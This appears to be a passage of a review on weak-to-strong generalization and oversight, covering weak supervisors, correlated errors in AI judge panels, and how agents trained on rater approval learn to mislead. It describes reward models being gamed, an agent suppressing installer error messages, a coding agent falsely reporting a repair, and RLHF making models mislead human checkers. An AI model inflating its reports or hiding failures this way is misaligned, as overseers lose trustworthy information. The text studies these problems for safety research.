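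*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) describes a situation in which a student can learn to use a feature that its supervisor cannot. Each artificial image contains easy signals, hard signals or both. The supervisor is a linear network that does no better than chance on images with only hard signals. When an image contains both, the supervisor labels it correctly from the easy signal, and the student can learn to associate the hard signal with the correct label. The student can then classify images with only hard signals. The proof requires enough images with both signals. The student cannot learn about B this way in the coin example, because the label stays the same when B changes, whatever A shows.

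### When more labels hurt

Early stopping helps if the student learns the intended task before it learns the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues observed that order in large language models, as the previous section described. Oh and colleagues also observed it. With plentiful data, their student reached near-zero test error while still disagreeing with many of its labels. When they trained it until it fit every label, its test error rose to about the supervisor's level.

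*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes why this order might arise in linear regression. Gradient descent learns quickly along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and very slowly along directions in which they vary little. In a limited number of steps, the student learns the supervisor's weights in the high-variance directions and avoids much of the noise in the others.

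Having few labels can have a similar effect. In a simplified example, the truth is a weighted sum of three unrelated measurements, each with variance 1, and the correct weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The supervisor learned from noisy data, and each of its weights is off by 0.3, so its mean squared error is 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. Suppose each example the supervisor labels lets the student recover one more of the supervisor's weights, in order, and the student leaves the rest at zero.

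| Labeled examples | Error from copied weights | Error from missing weights | Student's total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

One example is too few for the student, but two are better than three because the third weight was mostly error.

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove that a student can become more accurate than its supervisor in linear regression, where each example reveals a mixture of weights. Their supervisor and student have the same features and the same training method, without regularization or early stopping. The student does better only if the number of labels lies in a certain range. Under some conditions any number below the number of weights is enough, and under others the range is narrower or splits into two. If the student has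 more features than the supervisor, there are also conditions under which extra labels keep helping a large enough student. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) saw extra labels do harm in language models. Beyond some point, more examples labeled by the supervisor drove the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student had much more capacity.

Discarding a weight removes something the supervisor added by mistake, but it cannot restore something the supervisor left out, such as the weight on a measurement the supervisor could not see.

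EleutherAI, a research group that works with openly available models, offers a more general interpretation of why a student might first correct its supervisor's errors and later copy them. On this interpretation, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but pretraining has made the truth more probable to begin with. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, in a pattern the student could learn, and that pretraining favors the truth by 1,000 bits. A student that sticks to the truth has to treat the errors as random, while one that simulates the supervisor can predict every label perfectly. Each label therefore shifts the evidence toward simulation by about 0.47 bits on average, and simulation becomes more probable than the truth after about 2,130 labels. Neural networks do not update their beliefs by this exact rule, and nobody has measured how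 strongly pretraining favors the truth, but the calculation shows why a success with few labels may not last with many.

### Rewarding confidence

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues had the most success with a loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt performance when the student was not much larger than its supervisor, and it did not help on some datasets.

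In its simplest form, the method replaces each label L with the target

(1 − w)L + wh,

where h is the student's current prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and w is the weight on the student's own opinion. In the coin example, both labels with A = 1 are 0.5. Suppose that pretraining has left a flexible student with a slight lean in the right direction, so that it predicts a little over 0.5 when both coins show 1 and a little under 0.5 when only A does. With w = 0.5, the targets are 0.75 and 0.25. The student moves to those values, and its mean squared error falls from 1/8 to 1/32. If its initial lean was in the wrong direction, the targets trade places and its error rises to 9/32.

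The confidence loss therefore amplifies whatever the student already believes. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion *Weak to strong generalization eliciting strong capabilities* compared it to a pupil who rounds the teacher's meaning to the nearest concept the pupil is sure of, but was not certain how far the comparison goes. Such rounding works if the nearest concept is the right one.

EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with much smaller models, using a Qwen1.5 model with half a billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21, but the difference was not significant in either of two statistical tests (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). This is consistent with Burns and colleagues, whose gains were small for models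 of roughly these sizes.

EleutherAI also trained a fresh copy of the student on the first student's answers, used the student's internal features to find and remove the most suspicious labels, and tried two more loss functions. None of these methods consistently improved on simple training. The group suggests that simple training may already bring out nearly everything the model knows about these tasks.

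Xu and colleagues also find in theory that confident students gain more, and they recommend adding a second loss, reverse cross-entropy, which exchanges the roles of the label and the prediction. For a prediction p and a label L, it is

−p log L − (1 − p) log(1 − L).

If L is 0.5, this loss equals log 2 whatever the value of p. A completely unsure supervisor therefore has no effect on the student, whereas ordinary cross-entropy pulls the student towards 0.5. In their experiments, combining the two losses consistently improved the student. Ignoring such labels is useful when a calibrated supervisor has a blind spot, because the student can rely on its own knowledge where the supervisor is unsure. It does not help when the supervisor is confidently wrong, as a rater who has read a convincing but false summary would be.

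### Is human judgment easy to copy?

All of these mechanisms depend on the truth being easier for the student to reach than the supervisor's version of it. Optimists expect this to hold for advanced models. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. A weak supervisor's labels would then only have to indicate which of the things the model already knows is the one people want, and even quite inaccurate labels may be enough for that.

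Some of their evidence supports this view. They fitted linear classifiers to a model's internal features using true labels and got 72% accuracy on average, compared with 82% when they fine-tuned the whole model on true labels. When they first fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's labels and then fitted the linear classifier with true labels, accuracy was 78%. Training on the flawed labels therefore made the correct concept easier to extract from the model's features, though extracting it still required true labels.

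Burns and colleagues also raise two important doubts. The first is that their language models' pretraining data probably included many of the test tasks in some form, because people write about such things online, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to bring out. They tried to avoid this problem by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a later model that had learned from pictures without any labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet, but recognizing everyday objects is very different from doing tasks that no human can evaluate.

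Their other doubt is that future models may copy people more easily than today's students copy small models. If "what a person would say" is already a prominent concept in the model, training on labels from people may teach it to predict what a person would say instead of what is true. On this view, training on human judgments naturally produces a human simulator, and experiments with small models as supervisors make the problem look easier than it is.

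*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), a forum essay that shares its main title with Burns and colleagues' paper, extends the criticism. It expects the student to end up imitating its weaker supervisor once the student is strong enough and has enough labels. It acknowledges that a stronger model can't automatically imitate a weaker one, just as a computer must be far more powerful than an old games console to emulate it faithfully. The essay also argues that if success comes from steering the student towards the best behavior in its pretraining data, then top human performance is a likely ceiling. Anything beyond that would have to come from how the student generalizes by itself.

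As a remedy, the essay proposes limiting the total influence of the supervisor's labels, so that each further label counts for less and the sum stays below a fixed amount. In the earlier arithmetic, a limit of 500 bits would keep the truth ahead of simulation however many labels were added. But whoever sets the limit would have to guess the size of the truth's lead, and a limit that is too low may leave the student with too little information to identify its task. The essay describes its formal details as unfinished.

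For blind spots, the critics' argument about human judgment seems stronger. A student can fit ratings of a coding agent's work from the summary alone, and any good language model can probably judge easily whether a summary sounds convincing. Existing experiments cannot show how often a student would do this, because their supervisors are small models that read the same text as their students. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by having young schoolchildren supervise the strongest current models on questions that adults can check.

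Progress may come faster on methods than on that question. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that their AI agents outperform human researchers at proposing and testing ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Such comparisons, like PGR, depend on true labels. EleutherAI concludes that even if a model happens to generalize correctly, people will need some signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision to confirm it.

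## Does adding more supervisors correct their errors?

Developers who can't find one reliable supervisor often collect labels from several and combine them. This helps with errors that each supervisor makes independently, because the others usually outvote the one that is wrong, but voting can't correct an error that all of them share. A well-established method estimates supervisors' accuracy from their votes alone, but it assumes that their errors are independent.

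### Accuracy without true labels

Dunnmon and colleagues used the software described in *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) to combine their X-ray rules. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reduces the estimate of each rule's accuracy to a few lines of calculation.

Each label and the truth Y take the value +1 or −1. A rule's label times Y is +1 when the rule is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product is the rule's accuracy score, a, which equals the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones. A rule that is right 75% of the time scores 0.5, and one whose labels are random scores 0.

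Nobody can compute the score directly without Y. But Y² is always 1, so for two rules with labels L₁ and L₂,

L₁L₂ = (L₁Y)(L₂Y).

Suppose that the two classes are equally common, that each rule is equally accurate on both, and that the rules' errors are independent. The average of the right-hand side is then the product of the two scores:

E[L₁L₂] = a₁a₂.

The left-hand side depends only on the votes. Three rules give three such equations, and solving them for the first score gives

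a₁² = E[L₁L₂] E[L₁L₃] / E[L₂L₃].

If each pair of rules agrees on 62.5% of cases, every average product is 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25. Each squared score is then 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.25 = 0.25, so each score is 0.5 and each rule is right 75% of the time. A majority vote is right when all three rules or exactly two of them are right, and the probability of that is 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, or about 84%.

Three rules that are wrong 75% of the time would produce the same products, because each would score −0.5. Fu and colleagues can't rule this out from the votes, so they assume the rules do better than guessing on average.

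The software can use the scores to give better rules more weight. Products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, for example, imply accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. If the best rule says "abnormal" and the other two say "normal", the best rule's vote multiplies the odds of an abnormality by 9, and the other votes divide them by 4 and by 7/3. If the odds start even, the probability of an abnormality is then 49%, so the best rule almost balances the other two. In Dunnmon and colleagues' two X-ray projects, weighting the rules this way raised the ROC-AUC of the text labels by 8.5 points on average over a simple majority vote.

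### Three supervisors who see only A

Now suppose three supervisors see only coin A and say that Y is 1 whenever A is 1. They always agree, so every average product is 1 and the method estimates that each is right 100% of the time. Their actual accuracy is 75%, because they are wrong whenever A is 1 and B is 0. Three supervisors who saw both coins and never made a mistake would also always agree.

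Random slips make it clearer what the method measures. Suppose each supervisor misreports coin A in 10% of cases, independently of the others.

| | Estimated accuracy of each | True accuracy of each | Estimated accuracy of a majority vote | True accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slips | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Slips in 10% of cases | 90% | 70% | 97.2% | 73.6% |

The 90% estimate correctly measures how well each supervisor reports coin A. Voting removes most of the slips, and with more supervisors the vote's true accuracy would approach 75% while its estimated accuracy would approach 100%.

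Li and Cai show algebraically that adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all their predictions unchanged. Disagreements among supervisors therefore reveal how their errors differ, but not the part they have in common.

### Rules that copy each other

Some correlations are easier to handle. Suppose four rules are each 75% accurate and two of them are copies, perhaps because two clinicians had the same idea. If the software puts both copies and one independent rule into the formula, it estimates that the copies are 100% accurate, because they always agree, and that the independent rule is only 62.5% accurate. It then gives too little weight to the independent rule, which is the best evidence against the copies.

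Once the copies are identified, the software can avoid this by comparing each copy only with the two independent rules, which gives the correct score of 0.5 for all four. It can also count the copies as one vote. Fu and colleagues let the user specify which rules depend on one another, or estimate this from the votes, and Snorkel learns these dependencies automatically.

The repair requires other rules whose errors are unrelated to the copies' errors, and there are none among the supervisors who see only A. A developer who knew that all three relied on the same coin could count them as one supervisor. That would at least prevent false confidence in their agreement, but the developer still wouldn't know how accurate that one supervisor was.

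### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Language models increasingly supervise other models, often in panels. Panel members usually read the same text, so they have the same information, and they can also misread it in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

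*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found the same trend among 130 models. Its similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance, since two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. The paper warns that people may come to rely more on AI judges as mistakes get harder to spot, while the judges' own mistakes become more alike.

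To see what this does to a panel, suppose that each of k judges has errors with variance v, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average of their errors has variance (v/k)(1 + (k − 1)ρ). An average over independent judges would have the same variance with only

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

of them. This is the panel's effective number of judges. However large the panel grows, the number never exceeds 1/ρ.

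*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no panel with this correlation could be equivalent to more than 2.6. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, while a simulation with independent errors predicted 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting judges by their accuracy, or using an older relative of the method above to estimate their accuracy from how they agree with each other, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on any of four datasets.

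"Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, and some of the sentences are ambiguous. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, so ambiguity explains little of the result.

More recent models share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked several panels to pick the better chatbot response in 400 pairs with known preferences.

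| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading judges come from three different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding small models to the panel made the errors less correlated, but the small models were such weak judges that the majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading judges alone. On 300 further pairs about safety, the three leading judges had an average accuracy of 71%, but their majority vote was only 68% accurate.

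The correlation of 0.56 probably overstates how much these judges share real mistakes. When a reference label is incorrect, all the judges that answered correctly are marked wrong together, which raises the correlation. These judges are right 92% of the time, so they make few other errors to dilute this effect. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim deliberately corrupted up to 10% of the labels, the correlation among their small models barely changed, but those models made many more errors of their own than these judges do.

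A similar caution applies to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Unexpected outcomes cause part of any such correlation by making all forecasters wrong in the same direction, but they affect human forecasters too, so they don't explain the difference.

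At least one member of a panel often has the right answer, but a majority vote can still miss it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that for 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models was right. Their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that failed on a question usually chose the same wrong answer. Adding a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge. The study could not separate the possible causes, which include similar training and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference scores.

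### Which supervisor should a student learn from?

A supervisor with different information can help more than many with the same information. Like each of the three observers of A, a fourth supervisor who sees only B and answers 1 when B is 1 would be 75% accurate. Y is 1 exactly when an observer of A and the observer of B both answer 1, so their answers together determine Y. The agreement method would miss this. The two agree half of the time, so their average product is 0, which under this method implies that at least one of them is guessing. In a majority vote, the three observers of A would outvote the fourth supervisor.

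Li and Cai argue that ranking supervisors by accuracy can be misleading because a student inherits only some of its supervisor's errors. For example, suppose the truth is U, a measurement that the student can see, and V is an unrelated quantity that it can't see. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. One supervisor predicts 1.5U and has a mean squared error of 0.25. A second predicts U + V and has an error of 1. A student that fits a multiple of U to the first supervisor's labels learns 1.5U and keeps the whole error. If it trains on the second supervisor's labels instead, V averages out and the student learns U exactly, even though that supervisor's error is four times as large.

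As with the coins, the predictions alone don't reveal this. A developer also needs some true labels, but not necessarily many. With m supervisors and n true labels, Li and Cai show how to choose weights so that the student's expected squared error is at most v(m − 1)/n higher than with the best possible weights, where v is a limit on the average squared size of the true labels for any input. With five supervisors, 100 true labels and v = 1, the excess is at most 0.04, however many features the student uses.

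This guarantee compares the chosen mixture only with other mixtures of the same supervisors. Since the weights add up to 1, no choice of weights reduces an error that all the supervisors share. The theory also assumes squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels, and Li and Cai tested it only on artificial data.

Experiments with language models suggest the same. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, students gained more on tasks where their errors differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Students also picked up knowledge that only the supervisor had. They correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right but the same strong model got wrong when trained on true labels. This evidence is correlational because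 nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

### What trusted labels can establish

Snorkel needs no hand-labeled training data, but Ratner and colleagues still assume a small labeled set for developing the rules and a separate one for testing. In medical projects, experts can provide the test labels by looking at the images. Dunnmon and colleagues used a test set of 533 chest X-rays. At the typical reading time of 1 minute 38 seconds per film, the two radiologists who labeled them would need about 29 hours in total, while one person would need roughly 1,360 hours to label the 50,000 training films.

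A test set is much less useful if its labels come from supervisors with the same blind spot. Suppose an observer of coin A labels the test cases. The worse student then ranks higher, because a student that has copied this supervisor scores 100%, while one that has learned the correct rule from both coins scores 75%.

Language models that mark other models' answers can cause the same distortion. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The judges underrated more accurate models, sometimes marking their correct answers as wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike*, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

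A few trusted labels are enough to expose a large shared error. If supervisors agree on the wrong answer in 25% of cases, ten randomly chosen cases with trusted labels will include at least one such error about 94% of the time. Measuring the error rate precisely takes more labels. With 100 trusted labels, the 95% confidence interval around an accuracy of 75% extends about 8.5 percentage points either way.

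Rare blind spots are harder to find. If an error affects 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 cases will contain no example of it 37% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% takes a sample of about 300. Sampling suspicious cases more often can help, but only if someone already has some idea which cases are suspicious.

Researchers can also use trusted labels to choose a voting method. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim used 100 human-labeled examples per dataset to choose between a majority vote and rules designed for particular patterns of shared error. On eight collections of factual claims, the procedure chose the majority vote every time, so it helped there mainly by avoiding a worse method.

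Evaluators can use a few trusted labels to correct an AI judge's scores and then rely on the judge for everything else. Kohli reports a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that, if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. The corrections may also fail for a different model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so rates measured on one agent's work may not hold for another's.

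When the coding agent falsely reported a successful database repair, another supervisor reading its summary would have seen the same false claim. A trusted label would have to come from a check such as restarting the server. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends checking a random sample of runs with known selection probabilities, and correcting the judge's scores only for the kinds of work that the trusted labels cover. For other work, it recommends reporting a range of possible scores instead of a single figure. The protocol has not yet been tested on real agent evaluations with live judges.

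## What changes when the student can affect what the supervisor sees?

Radiologists finish their reports before anyone trains an image model on them, so the model's predictions can't change the text. The relation between the supervisor's evidence and the truth therefore stays the same throughout training, and every conditional expectation so far has relied on this. A coding agent, however, runs the commands, produces the files and writes the summary, so it partly determines the evidence its rater sees. A human simulator only repeats what a person would conclude from a video, but an agent's actions can change that conclusion.

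### Two coins as two parts of a job

A and B now stand for two parts of a job, each of which succeeds (1) or fails (0) depending on how the agent spends its effort. A might be getting a program to run, and B getting it to produce correct results. The job is worth 1 if both parts succeed and 0 otherwise, and the rater sees only A.

Until now, parts A and B have each succeeded half the time, independently of each other. The rater has therefore learned to score a job 0.5 when A succeeds and 0 when A fails, which equals E[Y | A]. The agent could adopt either of two new policies, both of which keep A and B independent.

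| Policy | A succeeds | B succeeds | True value | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Careful | 60% | 80% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Showy | 100% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The careful policy is worth more than twice as much as the showy one, but the showy one scores higher, so training on the scores will favor it. Both columns follow from short formulas:

true value = P(A = 1) × P(B = 1 | A = 1)

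average score = P(A = 1) × 0.5.

The value of 0.5 for P(B = 1 | A = 1) was correct for the old behavior, but it should be 0.8 for the careful policy and 0.2 for the showy one. B doesn't affect the score, so the agent gets a higher score whenever it can improve A by neglecting B.

Recalibrating the rater does not solve this. Suppose an audit of the showy policy's work shows that only 20% of the jobs where A succeeds are good, and the rater lowers its score for such jobs to 0.2. The showy policy's scores are calibrated again, but the careful policy would average only 0.12, so the showy one still scores higher. The rater would have to know which policy did each job, and give jobs where A succeeds a score of 0.8 for the careful policy and 0.2 for the showy one.

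A student that copied a calibrated supervisor inherited an error of 1/8, but its training did not make the supervisor less accurate. Here, the switch to the showy policy doubles the rater's mean squared error from 1/8 to 1/4, because A now always succeeds and the rater's score of 0.5 is always off by 0.5.

### What the rater believes happened

The same problem arises for agents that act over many steps in Lang and colleagues' model of raters who see only part of what happened. The return G of a run is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through. The rater's belief assigns a probability to each run that might have produced the observations, and G_obs is the average of G under that belief. When the rater compares two runs, the probability of preferring the first is

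1 / (1 + exp(−β(G_obs(first) − G_obs(second)))),

where a larger β means more consistent choices.

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback treats these choices as evidence about G, as if the rater had seen everything. If each state always produces the same observation, with unlimited comparisons the method learns G_obs instead, apart from a constant that makes no difference. The agent is then trained to maximize the return the rater believes it achieved, which in the job example is the average score.

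In this model, the rater's belief does not depend on the policy the agent actually follows. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would value it correctly on average, even without observing anything, but they call this case unrealistic.

They measure the rater's mistakes in each direction separately. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which the believed return exceeds the true return, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. Averaged over all of a policy's runs,

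believed return = true return + overestimation − underestimation.

For the careful policy this is 0.30 = 0.48 + 0.06 − 0.24, and for the showy policy 0.50 = 0.20 + 0.40 − 0.10.

Two kinds of failure follow, each defined by comparison with a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher believed return than the reference policy.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return than the reference policy.

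In overjustification, the agent gives up real value to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

Their theorem also assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under these assumptions, a policy that maximizes the believed return but is not truly optimal must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly optimal policy that does not maximize the believed return.

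This follows from the equation above. The policy that maximizes the believed return has a higher believed return and a lower true return than the truly optimal one, so its overestimation minus underestimation must be higher. Either overestimation has risen or underestimation has fallen. A rise in overestimation with a higher believed return is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation with a lower true return is overjustification.

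If the careful and showy policies are the only options, the showy one meets both definitions. Its underestimation error is lower only because it has fewer successes for the rater to undervalue. It gives the rater no better evidence, so calling it overjustified might seem odd, but the definitions describe averages and need not match the ordinary meaning of the words.

The theorem does not establish how often the two kinds of optimal policy differ, or how much value is lost when they do. It also assumes that the rater correctly computes expected returns from a belief about the whole run. Lang and colleagues say real people don't do this. They consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

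### An error message that nobody sees

Lang and colleagues' example of a software installer that can suppress error messages shows how both failures can arise from the same log. The agent has installed a driver, which is worth 1, and may try to install a second package. Success adds 10, a visible failure subtracts 5 and a hidden failure subtracts 6. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the rater assigns probability s to the agent having hidden a failure and 1 − s to it having stopped after the driver.

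The table gives the average returns for two cases. In one, the installation works half the time and s is 50%. In the other, it works 10% of the time and s is 90%.

| Agent's choice | True return (50% success) | Believed return (50% success) | True return (10% success) | Believed return (10% success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try, with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
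| Try, with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

When the installation works half of the time, the agent should try it with errors visible, but training favors suppressing them because this rater values an empty log at −2 and a visible failure at −4. Suppressing the errors is a case of deceptive inflation. If s rose above 5/6, the rater would value an empty log less than a visible failure, and training would no longer favor hiding errors.

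Suspicion causes a different problem when the installation will probably fail. The agent should stop after the driver, but stopping leaves the same log as a hidden failure, and the suspicious rater values that log at −4.4. Training therefore favors a visible attempt that will probably fail, which is overjustification. If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads standard training to the right choice, because it produces hidden failures when the rater is trusting and attempts that aren't worth making when the rater is suspicious.

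In simulations, Lang and colleagues confirmed the predicted switch between hiding and visible attempts. The simulated raters followed the model's assumptions, so the simulations tested the mathematics but not how people would respond to an empty log.

### Feedback that fits several goals

A developer who knew exactly what the rater sees and believes could try to correct for it and work out what the rater wants. Lang and colleagues prove that this may be impossible even with unlimited feedback. The developer can learn only the average return the rater expects after each observation, up to a constant, from the rater's choices. If the rewards change so that some runs gain value and others lose it, but the average change under the rater's belief is zero for every observation, the rater's choices stay the same. The ambiguity of the feedback is the set of all such changes.

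In the job example, let a job be worth u if both parts succeed and v if only A does. The rater thinks B succeeds half the time, so the score when A succeeds is (u + v)/2 = 0.5. The rater wants u = 1 and v = 0, which fits this score, but so do u = 0 and v = 1, or u = −9 and v = 10. An agent that learned either of the last two goals would try to make A succeed and B fail.

The software example has the same problem, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater considers both cases equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other doesn't change any of the rater's choices. An agent that learned the higher value for suppressed errors would always suppress them.

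Sometimes the ambiguity disappears. In another of the paper's examples, the log shows no output both when a package installs successfully and when the agent never tries to install it. The rater's choices between other runs determine the return for not trying, because those runs pass through states with the same rewards. Combined with the average return for a log with no output, this determines the return for a successful installation with no output.

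Not seeing B can lead to both irreducible error, which concerns outcomes, and ambiguity, which concerns goals. In the first case, it is clear what counts as success, but a rater who sees only A cannot tell whether B succeeded. In the second, an agent that sees both parts knows exactly what happened but may not be able to tell from the feedback whether B should succeed or fail.

Irreducible error can also occur without ambiguity. Suppose the rater sees both parts, but each observation has a 10% chance of being wrong. The rater is unsure about every job, but each of the four possible pairs of observations gives a different weighted average of the four outcomes' values, and these averages are enough to work out all four values. Lang and colleagues prove a general version for observations that are noisy but leave nothing out, if the rater updates beliefs correctly.

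The possible harm also differs. A forecaster who sees only A can keep the error to at most 0.5 by predicting 0.5. With ambiguous feedback, the agent may learn a goal that fits every choice the rater made, yet pursuing that goal can cause an arbitrarily large loss.

### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with human raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. A reward model scored the result. One version of it was trained on human judgments of similar arguments, and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers.

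The other task was programming. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

People then judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program. The freelancers could see all the evidence but did not have time to read it all, because the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens and finishing one in three minutes would have required reading more than 1,200 words a minute.

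| Training reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot come from the model failing different questions. People did not put in less effort either. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

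Those programs were harder to read, and faulty ones could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote. One program passed the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's program failed the rater's tests but passed 58.3% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

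The question-answering results now look much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that training had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. They asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and in about 86% to 88% of cases they did not. The reward model received no story. Because the trained model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, making the arguments sound better was almost the only way to earn more reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

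They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model that could read long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again cut the story for the trained model and withheld it from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the older setup probably contributed to the fall in accuracy in their first repetition.

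None of these runs tested a student that sees more than its supervisor. In each run, either both models lacked most of the story or both had all of it. Testing this would mean giving the story to the trained model and withholding it from the reward model. Wen and colleagues defended their setup by arguing that real raters also work with limited information. That argument is reasonable for the reward model, which stands in for a hurried rater. It is less convincing for the model being trained, since an agent can usually read the documents it is working on.

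Chandna and colleagues reran only the setting with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. In the programming experiment, training cut off about 30% of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Most descriptions were complete, though, so the programming result is better evidence that training on limited checks makes errors harder to find. But it comes from ten raters, and the increase in their errors was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

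Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users, as distinct from paid annotators.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studies misleading language as well as wrong answers by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. On a set of marketplace tasks, four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, but the comparison doesn't show that the misleading language caused the higher ratings.

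### Errors that survive review

The same incentive could affect AI agents that do research for human reviewers. One plan for making very capable AI safe is to have agents do more and more of the safety research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Training on reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss.

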